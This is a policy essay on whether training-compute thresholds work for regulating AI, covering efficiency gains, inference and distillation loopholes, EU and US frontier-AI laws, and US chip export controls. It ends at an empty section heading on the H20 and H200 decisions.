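*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues in detail that training FLOP is not a meaningful measure of risk and that a fixed number is not a sensible way to act on it. It calls the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Sara Hooker led the research group Cohere For AI at the time, and Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* condenses the argument for policymakers.

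Much of the evidence comes from small models that beat large ones. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best scores by models with fewer than 13 billion weights rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Aya 23, with 8 billion weights, easily beat BLOOM, which has 176 billion.

These comparisons show how fast small models improved, but a model's size is not the same as its training compute. According to Epoch AI, training the smallest Llama 3 model, with 8 billion weights, took about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, more than the 5.8 × 10^23 that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives for BLOOM. Part of the improvement therefore came from extra training compute, which a FLOP threshold measures.

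Hooker's stronger argument is that a regulator cannot justify a particular threshold without knowing which capabilities appear at which amount of compute. Scaling laws predict a model's loss, but they are much less reliable at predicting performance on specific tasks, and researchers often fit them to fewer than 100 models. The ability to write code has improved predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute, while other abilities have improved erratically. Neither the United States nor the EU explained why it chose its threshold.

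Fixed thresholds are less suited to training compute than to medicine, because the compute that goes into AI models changes every year and a few enormous models use most of it. Hospitals can give extra care to babies below a certain birth weight because birth weights hardly change from one decade to the next.

Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker's essay lacked nuance about what thresholds are for. They also expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, so regulators would have time to adjust. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, by a critic of thresholds, accepts a similar but narrower use for them. It calls the American threshold "a plausible first draft", good enough to get a few leading companies talking to the government but probably ineffective for rules that impose real costs.

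A first filter can be crude and still be useful, provided that it rarely misses the models that matter most.

### Better methods and a fixed line

Suppose a capability first appears in a model that took C FLOP to train, and software efficiency improves s-fold a year. A developer can then build a model with the same capability below a threshold of T FLOP after

ln(C/T) ÷ ln(s) years.

If a capability first took 10^26 FLOP to train, the compute needed for it falls below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP after about two years when efficiency improves 3-fold a year, and after one year when it improves 10-fold.

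The estimated training compute of DeepSeek's R1 was less than half the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Inflection-2, a much weaker model from 2023, took about 10^25 FLOP to train, according to its developer. Judged by compute alone, Inflection-2 would deserve more scrutiny than R1.

A regulator could lower the threshold as training methods improve. If methods became three times as efficient each year, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have to fall to 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP after three years to keep covering the same capability. If chips also became cheaper, a run of that size would then cost about $80,000, starting from the rental price that Heim and Koessler assumed. If efficiency instead rose 10-fold each year, a run at the resulting threshold would cost about $2,000.

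A lower compute threshold would soon apply to many people. By May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, almost ten times as many as it had found above 10^25. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites Puri's research on attacks that use miniaturised AI systems. Puri found that models well below the thresholds can be dangerous, but that a limit low enough to stop them would disrupt many harmless academic and business uses.

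Heim and Koessler see a dilemma in how to adjust the compute threshold as training methods improve. Better methods are a reason to lower it, because the same capability takes less compute, but also a reason to raise it, because more small developers can build capable models and would have to carry the burden of regulation. Cheaper chips support only the second argument, since they let more people reach the threshold without making a model of a given size more dangerous. Heim and Koessler treat the rate of efficiency gains as an upper limit on how fast the threshold might need to fall. If society gets better at coping with a capability, the threshold could fall more slowly, stay where it is or rise.

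Another possible fix is to set the threshold in effective compute, which multiplies training compute by the gain in efficiency since a reference year. A model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, using methods four times as efficient as those of the reference year, would count as 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

Effective compute would solve the problem if anyone could measure the gain reliably. But Ho's estimates of the yearly improvement range from 2-fold to 50-fold, so one year after the reference date, the same model could count as anything from 10^25 to 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The figure also depends on which test defines equal performance, and a developer can run that test only after training. Heim and Koessler think effective compute is useful inside companies, which know their own methods, but they currently advise regulators against using it.

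### Compute spent after training

Training thresholds leave out the computation that a model does while answering. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argued that this omission could break the whole approach. A reasoning model can work on a problem for longer, or make many attempts and choose the best, and its results improve as inference compute grows. Ord cites studies which suggest that ten times as much inference often helps about as much as 3 to 10 times as much pre-training. Towards the middle of that range, a model that took C FLOP to train, and that now gets m times the usual inference compute, performs like a model that took

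C × m^0.7 FLOP.

If C is 10^24 FLOP and m is 10,000, the result is about 6 × 10^26 FLOP. The model's training compute would be a tenth of the EU threshold, but it would perform like a model trained with well over the old American threshold. At the two ends of the range, the result would be 10^26 or 10^28 FLOP.

The formula fails once extra inference stops helping, and Ord acknowledged that many techniques soon reach that point. But OpenAI had already shown that its o3 model could use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model. The gains are largest for tasks whose solutions are easy to check, such as mathematics and programming. Success in hacking is often easy to check too, because an attacker can see whether an attempt worked.

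In 2024 Heim and Koessler were less worried, and doubted that improvements made after pre-training would let a model skip several generations. They cited estimates that such improvements were equivalent to 5 to 20 times as much training compute, and suggested setting the threshold about ten times lower as a safety buffer. In Ord's example the gain is roughly 600-fold, far more than that buffer allows for.

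Cost limits how widely anyone can use extra compute to produce better answers. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, one that uses 10,000 times the compute costs $100. That is too expensive for each of millions of scam messages, but cheap for an attacker with one valuable target.

A regulator can't easily count inference compute toward a training threshold. As Ord points out, doing so would shift the regulation from dangerous objects to dangerous uses. The same model could be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another, and the developer wouldn't know at release which customers would cross it. Ord tentatively suggests a second, lower threshold of perhaps 10^24 FLOP for models that have learned to benefit from a lot of inference. Leading developers now routinely train their models to reason, so the lower threshold would be the one that applies to them.

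*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines ways to supervise inference directly, for example through the companies that run the models. Fifteen of its twenty mechanisms already have a technical basis in commercial use. None was adequate against a capable state running its own copy of a model, and mechanisms that depend on a service provider become less effective when people run open-weight models on their own computers.

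### Compute hidden in other models

A developer could also train a large teacher model, never release it, and sell a smaller student distilled from it. The student might perform almost as well even though its training compute was below the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* attributes this example to Pistillo and Villalobos, who also describe developers enlarging a model after its initial training or fine-tuning an existing one. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original compute. In *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, the law firm Fenwick doubts that hiding a teacher would work in the EU, because regulators there can also classify a model by its test results.

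Counting the teacher's compute toward the student's total would be difficult when different companies train the two models, and it could cover very small projects. If the teacher took 10^26 FLOP and the student 5 × 10^24, including the teacher would move the student from below the EU line to far above it. A company that trains both models can report both figures. But a company that distils a rival's model through paid access doesn't know how much compute the teacher took, and the rival has little reason to reveal it. If every student's total included all of its teacher's compute, a small model that a university group trained on a few thousand chatbot answers would also cross the line.

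Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, because the later stages usually added about 1% to the total and counting them would require developers to measure again every time someone adjusted the model. Reasoning models have weakened the first reason. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute, the compute spent on those later stages, tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at 1% of pre-training compute would match it after eight months, so growth that fast could not last long.

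The EU AI Act refers to "cumulative" training compute, which an explanatory passage says includes compute used for fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warns that regulators may still have to interpret that wording quite broadly to cover the real source of a reasoning model's abilities.

Many AI products combine several models, and Hooker notes that the rules do not say whether to add up their training compute. A group of modest models with access to search and other tools can be more dangerous than any of them alone.

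### Small models for biology

Biological models such as AlphaFold need much less training compute than chatbots. ESM3, which works with protein data, took about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's general threshold for systemic risk. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the European Commission could still classify it as a systemic risk, partly because of the type of data it takes in and produces.

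The 2023 American order set a separate, lower threshold for biological models to address this. Hooker reports that one protein model, xTrimoPGLM, already exceeded it by a factor of six, and that many others were within a factor of ten. These models didn't seem clearly more dangerous than earlier ones, so the threshold may have been too low. Developers could also easily avoid it by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data, so that the much higher general threshold applied instead. Hooker gives the example of Galactica, which had some biological ability but probably did not count as a biological model under the order.

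Heim and Koessler were unsure whether a compute threshold makes sense for biological models. Researchers have published little on how these models improve with compute, and data quality seems to matter more for them than for chatbots. Specialised biological tools also take roughly a hundredth of the compute of general models, so many laboratories could afford to train one above any useful threshold.

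### More models above the line every year

As budgets grow and chips get cheaper, more developers can afford to train models with 10^25 FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives a median projection of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028.

Kumar and Manning began with the world's total AI compute. The compute used to train notable models had grown 6.3-fold a year, while another forecast of AI compute used a rate of 3.4-fold. They gave the slower rate three times as much weight, which produced growth of about 4.1-fold a year. They assumed that 40% of total AI compute would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

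They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes. Between 2017 and 2023, each size class received roughly ten times as much total compute as the class ten times smaller. They also assumed that the largest model of each year would take between 5% and 50% of the total. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different values to get the medians and 90% ranges below.

| Number of models | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
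|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP, cumulative | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, cumulative | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest model, new each year | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

Kumar and Manning checked the method against the years 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within the predicted range. They had used data from the same years to build the model, so this supports the method less than a test on other years would.

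The count so far agrees with the projection for the lower threshold. Epoch AI counted 33 models above 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025, about halfway between the projected 23 for the end of 2024 and 45 for the end of 2025. It couldn't determine whether another 22 models were above the threshold. When a company doesn't publish enough detail, Epoch AI often infers training compute from test scores, with an average error of about 2.2-fold. The newest models on its list date from mid-2025, so 33 is a minimum for December 2026, and the list can't be used to confirm the projected 77.

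The same list includes only two models estimated to exceed the higher threshold of 10^26 FLOP, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4. The projection for the end of 2025 was seven. A separate forecast by Epoch AI put the number at around 30 by the start of 2027, with a cautious case of 10 and an aggressive case of 80, and at more than 200 by 2030. The two forecasts roughly agree, but both rely on the same database of notable models. That database leaves out many smaller models, so the true number above a fixed threshold is likely to be higher, especially once the frontier has moved far beyond that threshold.

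Whether most of those 165 models would be false positives depends on what the threshold is meant to catch. By the end of 2028, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP may have used a hundredth or a thousandth as much compute as the largest model, so regulators would learn little about new capabilities from it. But if software efficiency improves 3-fold a year, that model would be as capable as one trained with about 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP in 2023, and much more capable than GPT-4 was. If GPT-4's successors had dangerous capabilities that society still can't defend against, the model deserves scrutiny however many others there are.

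### GPT-5 and a line that moves

A regulator that cares mainly about new capabilities could tie the threshold to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning found that about 15 models a year would be within a factor of ten of that run, a manageable and steady number. It is steady partly because they assumed that compute is allocated by size relative to the largest model. The actual number was 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021 and 11 in 2023, which is still much steadier than the number of models above a fixed threshold.

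This approach works only if the most capable models are also among the largest. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defended thresholds on the grounds that frontier language models "have consistently been those trained with the most compute". GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was an exception.

Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier the same year, and still did better on many useful tasks such as coding and search. Each earlier GPT generation had taken roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. At that rate, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pre-training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

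Epoch AI attributes this to new methods of training models to reason. In its illustration, a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now get the same performance with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. The tenfold saving on pre-training is a rough estimate from limited data. OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more time and experiments, and Anthropic's models were already ahead at coding.

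GPT-5 probably still exceeded the EU's fixed threshold, as Epoch AI believes OpenAI's earlier reasoning models did. A moving threshold set at a tenth of the largest known training run might not have covered it. The largest known run at the time was Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would have put the threshold at 5 × 10^25. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, just above that threshold, and GPT-5 took less than GPT-4.5. However, the GPT-4.5 estimate is very uncertain, and Mertens and colleagues put the figure about 60 times higher.

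Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a similar case, having matched Grok-3 with much less compute. A threshold set at a tenth of Grok-3's training compute would have been 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet used 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, but the estimate's range includes values both above and below that threshold.

The drop in training compute may have been temporary. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to take more compute than GPT-4.5, because post-training would soon be a large part of the total and expanding it further would add substantially more. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI's total spending on compute for research and development, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5 weakens the case for using the size of one training run to identify the most capable model, but looking at the developers that spend heavily on compute is still a good way to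 find it.

### Remedies that conflict

Most changes to the threshold reduce one kind of error by increasing the other.

| Change | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models caught |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the fixed line | Fewer | More |
| Raise the fixed line | More | Fewer |
| Tie the line to the largest run | More, as older capabilities get cheaper | Fewer |
| Count the teacher's compute | Fewer | More |
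| Test models above the line | No change | Fewer |
| Test some models below the line | Fewer | Little change, but more testing |

Hooker proposes replacing the single number with an index of several measures, including tests for the specific risks a government cares about, and examining the top 5% to 10% of models each year. The EU also uses a relative threshold to define the risk of poverty, an income below 60% of the median, which moves without new legislation. An index could catch an efficient model like GPT-5, and a fixed percentage would give regulators a predictable workload.

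A threshold set as a percentage would cover the same share of models whether all of them are dangerous or none are. Developers also couldn't know before training whether a model would qualify, because that would depend on which models other developers released that year.

Tests of a model's capabilities measure risk more directly than training compute does, but it is hard to prove that a model can't do something, and small changes in the wording of a question can change the result. Heim and Koessler would therefore keep compute as the first step. They also suggest combining it with the number of users to find models whose failures would affect many people.

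Their principle that stricter duties call for higher thresholds could partly resolve the conflict between avoiding false positives and avoiding false negatives. A regulator could require a short notification above a low threshold and expensive evaluations only above a much higher one. Developers of low-risk models caught by the low threshold would only have to submit the notification, so the regulator could set that threshold low enough to miss fewer risky models.

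No practical compute threshold will catch a small biological model or a model distilled from a rival's. To find such models, testers have to choose what to test based on apparent capabilities. American and British government testers already do this with prominent open-weight models such as Kimi K3. Tests that begin after the developer has published the weights are too late to restrict access, but defenders can still use the results.

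## What laws now use to decide which developers to regulate

Most AI safety laws still contain a compute threshold, but American legislators now combine it with tests of a company's size.

In the United States, only the states have passed laws that set which AI developers to regulate. President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on AI in January 2025, which ended the federal duty to report training runs above 10^26 operations. Four months later, his administration dropped the AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule that used the same threshold to control exports of model weights. Congress has not replaced either. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

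The federal government holds back some models without any published threshold. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group ARI, describes the administration as regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria". A fixed threshold, despite its faults, lets developers work out in advance whether it applies to them.

### The EU's threshold and the rules around it

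The EU has kept its threshold of 10^25 FLOP and the duties that come with it. The European Commission can raise or lower the threshold without new legislation, unless the European Parliament or the member states object. It can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk because of its capabilities or its number of users.

The threshold for having any duties is much lower. Commission guidelines from July 2025 generally treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or can turn text into images or video. Its provider has to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open-weight models can be exempt from some of the documentation duties.

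Under the same guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification took more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, the threshold is 2 × 10^24 FLOP, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

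### Regulating the company instead of the model

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, proposed that the law should target companies rather than models. Its sample rule covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is only an illustration.

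They were responding partly to SB 1047, a California bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and costing over $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. OpenAI had just released its first reasoning models, including o1-mini, which was better at coding and mathematics than many frontier models and almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

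Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that compute is hard to define in law, as well as being a weak proxy for risk. If a training run fails and the developer restarts it from a saved copy, do the lost operations count? If a regulated model discovers a more efficient design, and the developer uses that design to train a new model below the threshold, is the new model regulated too? Legislators could answer these questions, but states might answer them differently, and the answers would need frequent revision.

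Some dangers also have little to do with any one model. A developer might let a foreign government steal an important training method, or fail to notice that an employee is sabotaging its safety systems. It might own two models that could be dangerous only in combination, such as one that acts autonomously but knows nothing about weapons and a weaker one that has that knowledge.

For this reason the paper compares AI developers to banks. Regulators supervise the whole bank because a failure inside it can make a safe financial product risky overnight. They approve drugs one at a time, since a drug that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous when the manufacturer changes its procedures. An AI developer could similarly have to disclose, at regular intervals, any major new capabilities it has found in the systems it is training, storing or using, without anyone having to decide whether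 an updated model counts as a new one.

A rule could instead apply to any company whose model shows a dangerous capability. But that would give developers a reason not to look for one, and regulators depend heavily on what developers find.

A company could try to avoid a spending test by splitting its budget among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan think regulators could treat companies under common control as one, as they do in banking. So few companies are at the frontier that an attempt to hide would be obvious.

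They have a weaker answer to the objection that small developers escape regulation. If dangerous capabilities spread widely, they expect that strict rules on who may possess a model would threaten personal liberty and might not work. They recommend investing heavily in the resilience of critical infrastructure, but admit that "we do not have any very good answer" to how to regulate developers behind the frontier.

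A spending test identifies the leading developers better than a compute threshold does, because it would cover OpenAI whether or not GPT-5 took more compute than its predecessor. But it would not work any longer as a limit on capabilities, because within a few years a company could match today's leading models while spending far less than the amount that triggers regulation.

### California's compromise

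Ball and Ramakrishnan also described a halfway option, in which the law covers a whole company once it trains one very large model. California adopted something close to this in September 2025 with SB 53, and added a revenue test.

Under SB 53, a company becomes a "frontier developer" when it trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It must then publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. A frontier developer with revenue above $500 million in the previous year must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

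Legislators narrowed the bill before it passed. According to a September analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), they raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed both a requirement for independent audits and the attorney general's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer. A state department reviews the definitions every year, but it can only recommend that the legislature change them.

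New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports. They use much the same definitions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which describes the Illinois law as it stood before the governor signed it. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California's deadline depends on the incident's severity (compared in CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*). The numbers in these laws change only if the legislatures amend them.

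California still has to make choices about how to carry out its law, including which companies it should cover, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026).

### The federal bills of 2026

In June 2026 members of Congress circulated a draft called the Great American AI Act, which used revenue to decide which frontier developers had duties. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that this left a gap, because a laboratory well funded by investors but with no revenue could train frontier models without having any duties under the draft.

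The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, tries to close this gap with three tiers. The bill sets the tests for the tiers, and a *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Trahan, a co-sponsor, describes the duties. Each tier's duties include those of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
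| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model, report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework, undergo a yearly audit, register |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending over 36 months | Pay a licensed outside organisation for continuous assessment |

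The top tier would contain roughly five companies, according to the LessWrong post. A laboratory without sales would now be a frontier developer and have to file the basic reports. But the upper tiers require both revenue and spending, so a laboratory that spent $5 billion and sold nothing would still need no safety framework or audit. A rule based on spending alone, like Ball and Ramakrishnan's, would cover that laboratory.

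The bill lets a Commerce Department official raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds, but not lower them. When setting them, the official must consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, even though these are a reason to lower the compute threshold.

The July version would also have overridden the three state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's revised version and two newer bills would not override stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). If one of these bills passes in that form, developers may face both state and federal thresholds.

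One of the newer bills, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require companies to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. The other, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block dangerous releases. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act as a law for frontier models but does not define them numerically.

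The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI order a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow, or the inputs used to develop them, according to Hashim and colleagues. Compute is one of those inputs, so the government could restrict it directly as well as use it to decide which developers to regulate.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect after 18 months. In that time, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about 5-fold if software efficiency improves 3-fold a year, and about 32-fold if it improves 10-fold a year. Any compute threshold in the final text would be out of date by that much when it took effect.

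Anthropic has drafted its own bill, which reportedly uses a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post quoted by 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He says leading models are at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the draft's threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

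Sacks is right that many companies could afford to cross such a threshold. But a test of company size could still exempt most start-ups. An earlier proposal, Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, included one based on revenue or research spending.

### A small firm with a distilled model

Suppose a firm earns $20 million a year and spends $15 million a year on AI development. It buys answers from a leading closed model and trains a general-purpose model on them, using 10^24 FLOP in total. The training run costs about $700,000 at the rental price Heim and Koessler assumed. The firm's model turns out to be very good at finding software flaws.

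| Rule | How the firm compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order (revoked) | Compute 100 times below the general threshold | No duty to report |
| EU AI Act | Compute above 10^23 FLOP but below 10^25 | Basic duties, and more if the Commission classifies the model as a systemic risk |
| California, New York and Illinois | Compute 100 times below the threshold | No frontier developer duties |
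| FRONTIER Act, July version | Enough revenue for the "large" tier, but too little compute and spending | No duties |
| Anthropic's draft, as Sacks describes it | Compute ten times below the threshold | Not a frontier model |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample rule | Spending at 1.5% of the trigger | Not covered |
| SAFE AI and MONITOR Acts | Depends on how the final law defines the models it covers | Uncertain |

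Counting the compute that produced the teacher's answers would hardly change these results. DeepSeek's distillation of R1 used about 4 billion tokens. A model that uses 37 billion weights per token performs roughly two operations per weight, so generating these tokens takes about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, or 0.03% of the firm's total. The firm would cross a threshold only if the law also counted the compute used to train the teacher.

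The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model, but only if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million, about seven times what this firm spent.

The teacher model's developer might not have to report anything either. The FRONTIER Act's list of critical safety incidents includes theft of a model's weights, but a customer who trains a model on purchased answers does not take the weights.

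The result could change if the firm instead fine-tuned a downloaded model that had taken more than 10^26 FLOP to train. The FRONTIER Act counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning, so the firm could arguably become a frontier developer after a very small modification. Under the EU's one-third rule, the same modification would not make the firm a provider.

Under the 2023 order, a firm that used 10^24 operations to train a model mainly on biological sequences would have had to report the run, because the threshold for such models was 10^23. The FRONTIER Act has no separate threshold for biology. It covers only models trained on broad data for a wide range of tasks, so it excludes specialised protein models however much compute the developer uses.

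Legislators have therefore kept compute thresholds and, in the United States, added tests of company size. A company's size matters only if its model exceeds the compute threshold, so the size tests can only exempt developers from duties or reduce those duties. This spares small companies whose large models are harmless, but it doesn't help regulators reach a dangerous model below the threshold. Among the laws in force, only the EU's lets regulators impose systemic-risk duties on the firm in the example, and only after someone has noticed what the model can do.

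## How chip export controls work and what they achieve

AI safety laws apply to one model or one company at a time, so they can miss a dangerous model that someone trained cheaply. Export controls instead limit how many AI chips a country's developers can get. A company needs a government licence to ship listed goods to certain countries or buyers, and the American rules mainly target China.

Epoch AI points out that a developer short of chips can't run as many experiments, train as large a model or serve as many users. Cheaper training removes only part of this disadvantage. Suppose a leading developer has 100,000 chips, a rival has 10,000, and each chip runs one copy of a model. If better software lets each chip run two copies, the rival can run 20,000, twice as many as before, but the leader can run 200,000, which is still ten times as many as the rival.

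Export controls can therefore help preserve a lead, but they can't keep a particular capability out of reach for long. That suits their official purpose, which concerns competition between states. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, said it wanted to limit China's military modernisation, and cited China's goal of surpassing the military capabilities of the United States and its allies.

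### Lithography, factories, memory and packaging

Restricting finished chips would achieve little if China could easily make its own. In October 2022 the United States therefore also restricted exports of American tools and components to Chinese factories that can make advanced chips (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022).

China can't buy extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, so its factories have to use an older technique and print the finest patterns in several passes. The extra passes slow production and raise costs. Epoch AI (2026) expects this to keep SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, from making anything denser than 5-nanometre-class chips until at least the end of the decade. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, roughly half the 224 million or so that TSMC's process for Nvidia's Rubin chips fits.

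A less mature factory also wastes more of its output. If defects fall at random across a wafer, the share of chips without a defect is about

e^(−D × A),

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the chip's area. With a hypothetical 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 26% of chips measuring 665 square millimetres would be free of defects, compared with 45% of those measuring 400. Huawei shrank the two processors in its Ascend chips by about this much between the 910C and the 950, probably to get more working ones out of SMIC.

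High-bandwidth memory is currently the tightest limit on Huawei. The Bureau of Industry and Security added controls on it in December 2024, but by then Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign memory stacks, enough for one to two million of Huawei's Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. The bureau knew that advance notice leads to stockpiling. When companies asked for more time before such rules took effect, it replied that another six months in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stock up on equipment and parts.

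Packaging, the step that joins processors to memory, matters more as other ways to increase computing power close off. Huawei plans to quadruple the performance of its chips between 2026 and 2028. SMIC's next manufacturing process will be only about 20% denser, so most of the gain has to come from putting more silicon into each package. Larger packages are harder to assemble, and each failure wastes a greater number of expensive parts.

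### Which chips need a licence

The main measure in the rules is total processing performance (TPP), which is

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number.

Multiplying by the number of bits stops a chip from scoring higher just because it uses less precise numbers. The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 312 × 16, or 4,992, just above the original limit of 4,800.

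Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if it was fast at both arithmetic and exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections but about the same arithmetic speed as the A100 and H100. Chinese companies could buy them legally for a year.

In October 2023 the bureau dropped the connection test. A data-centre chip now needed a licence if its TPP was at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a high performance density (TPP relative to chip area). Export Compliance Daily reported that officials wanted to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips into an equally powerful system. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains the lower limit similarly.

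Nvidia then designed the H20, which had only about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed but high memory bandwidth. Bandwidth often matters more than arithmetic speed for inference, because a chip has to read a model's weights from memory repeatedly to generate an answer. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes the H20 as arguably better than the H100 at serving users. TPP and the H100-equivalents based on it don't reflect this advantage.

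The table gives ChinaTalk's estimates of legal Chinese purchases.

| Nvidia chip | Legal to sell until | Main difference from the restricted chips | Units bought | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | October 2022 | None | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| A800 | October 2023 | Slower connections | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| H800 | October 2023 | Slower connections | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | April 2025 | Slower arithmetic | 1.5 million | 224,000 |

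The controls also reach chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan, because the United States claims authority over certain foreign goods made with American technology. But a manufacturer may not know who its real customer is. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* cites an allegation that Huawei obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies. Under the 2023 rule, manufacturers were already supposed to treat an order from a company with a Chinese parent as a warning sign if the chip had more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. Later rules made manufacturers presume that certain advanced chips are restricted unless they can show otherwise.

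### A worldwide rule that never took full effect

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Framework. It would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere, with easier terms for some countries and companies. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025) describes a bargain in which buyers who accepted security conditions could get large clusters and the most advanced American models.

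The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) also placed the weights of certain advanced closed models under export control for the first time. Chip controls are easier to get around if someone can export the finished model, because running a few copies takes far fewer chips than training it. The rule left out open-weight models, which anyone can download anyway. Its threshold of 10^26 operations would have become outdated like the others.

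Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the framework, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework, after industry and allied governments protested. It promised a replacement but left companies unsure which parts still applied. The administration formally withdrew the framework eighteen months later, in November 2026, which removed the export category for model weights.

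### The H20 and H200 decisions

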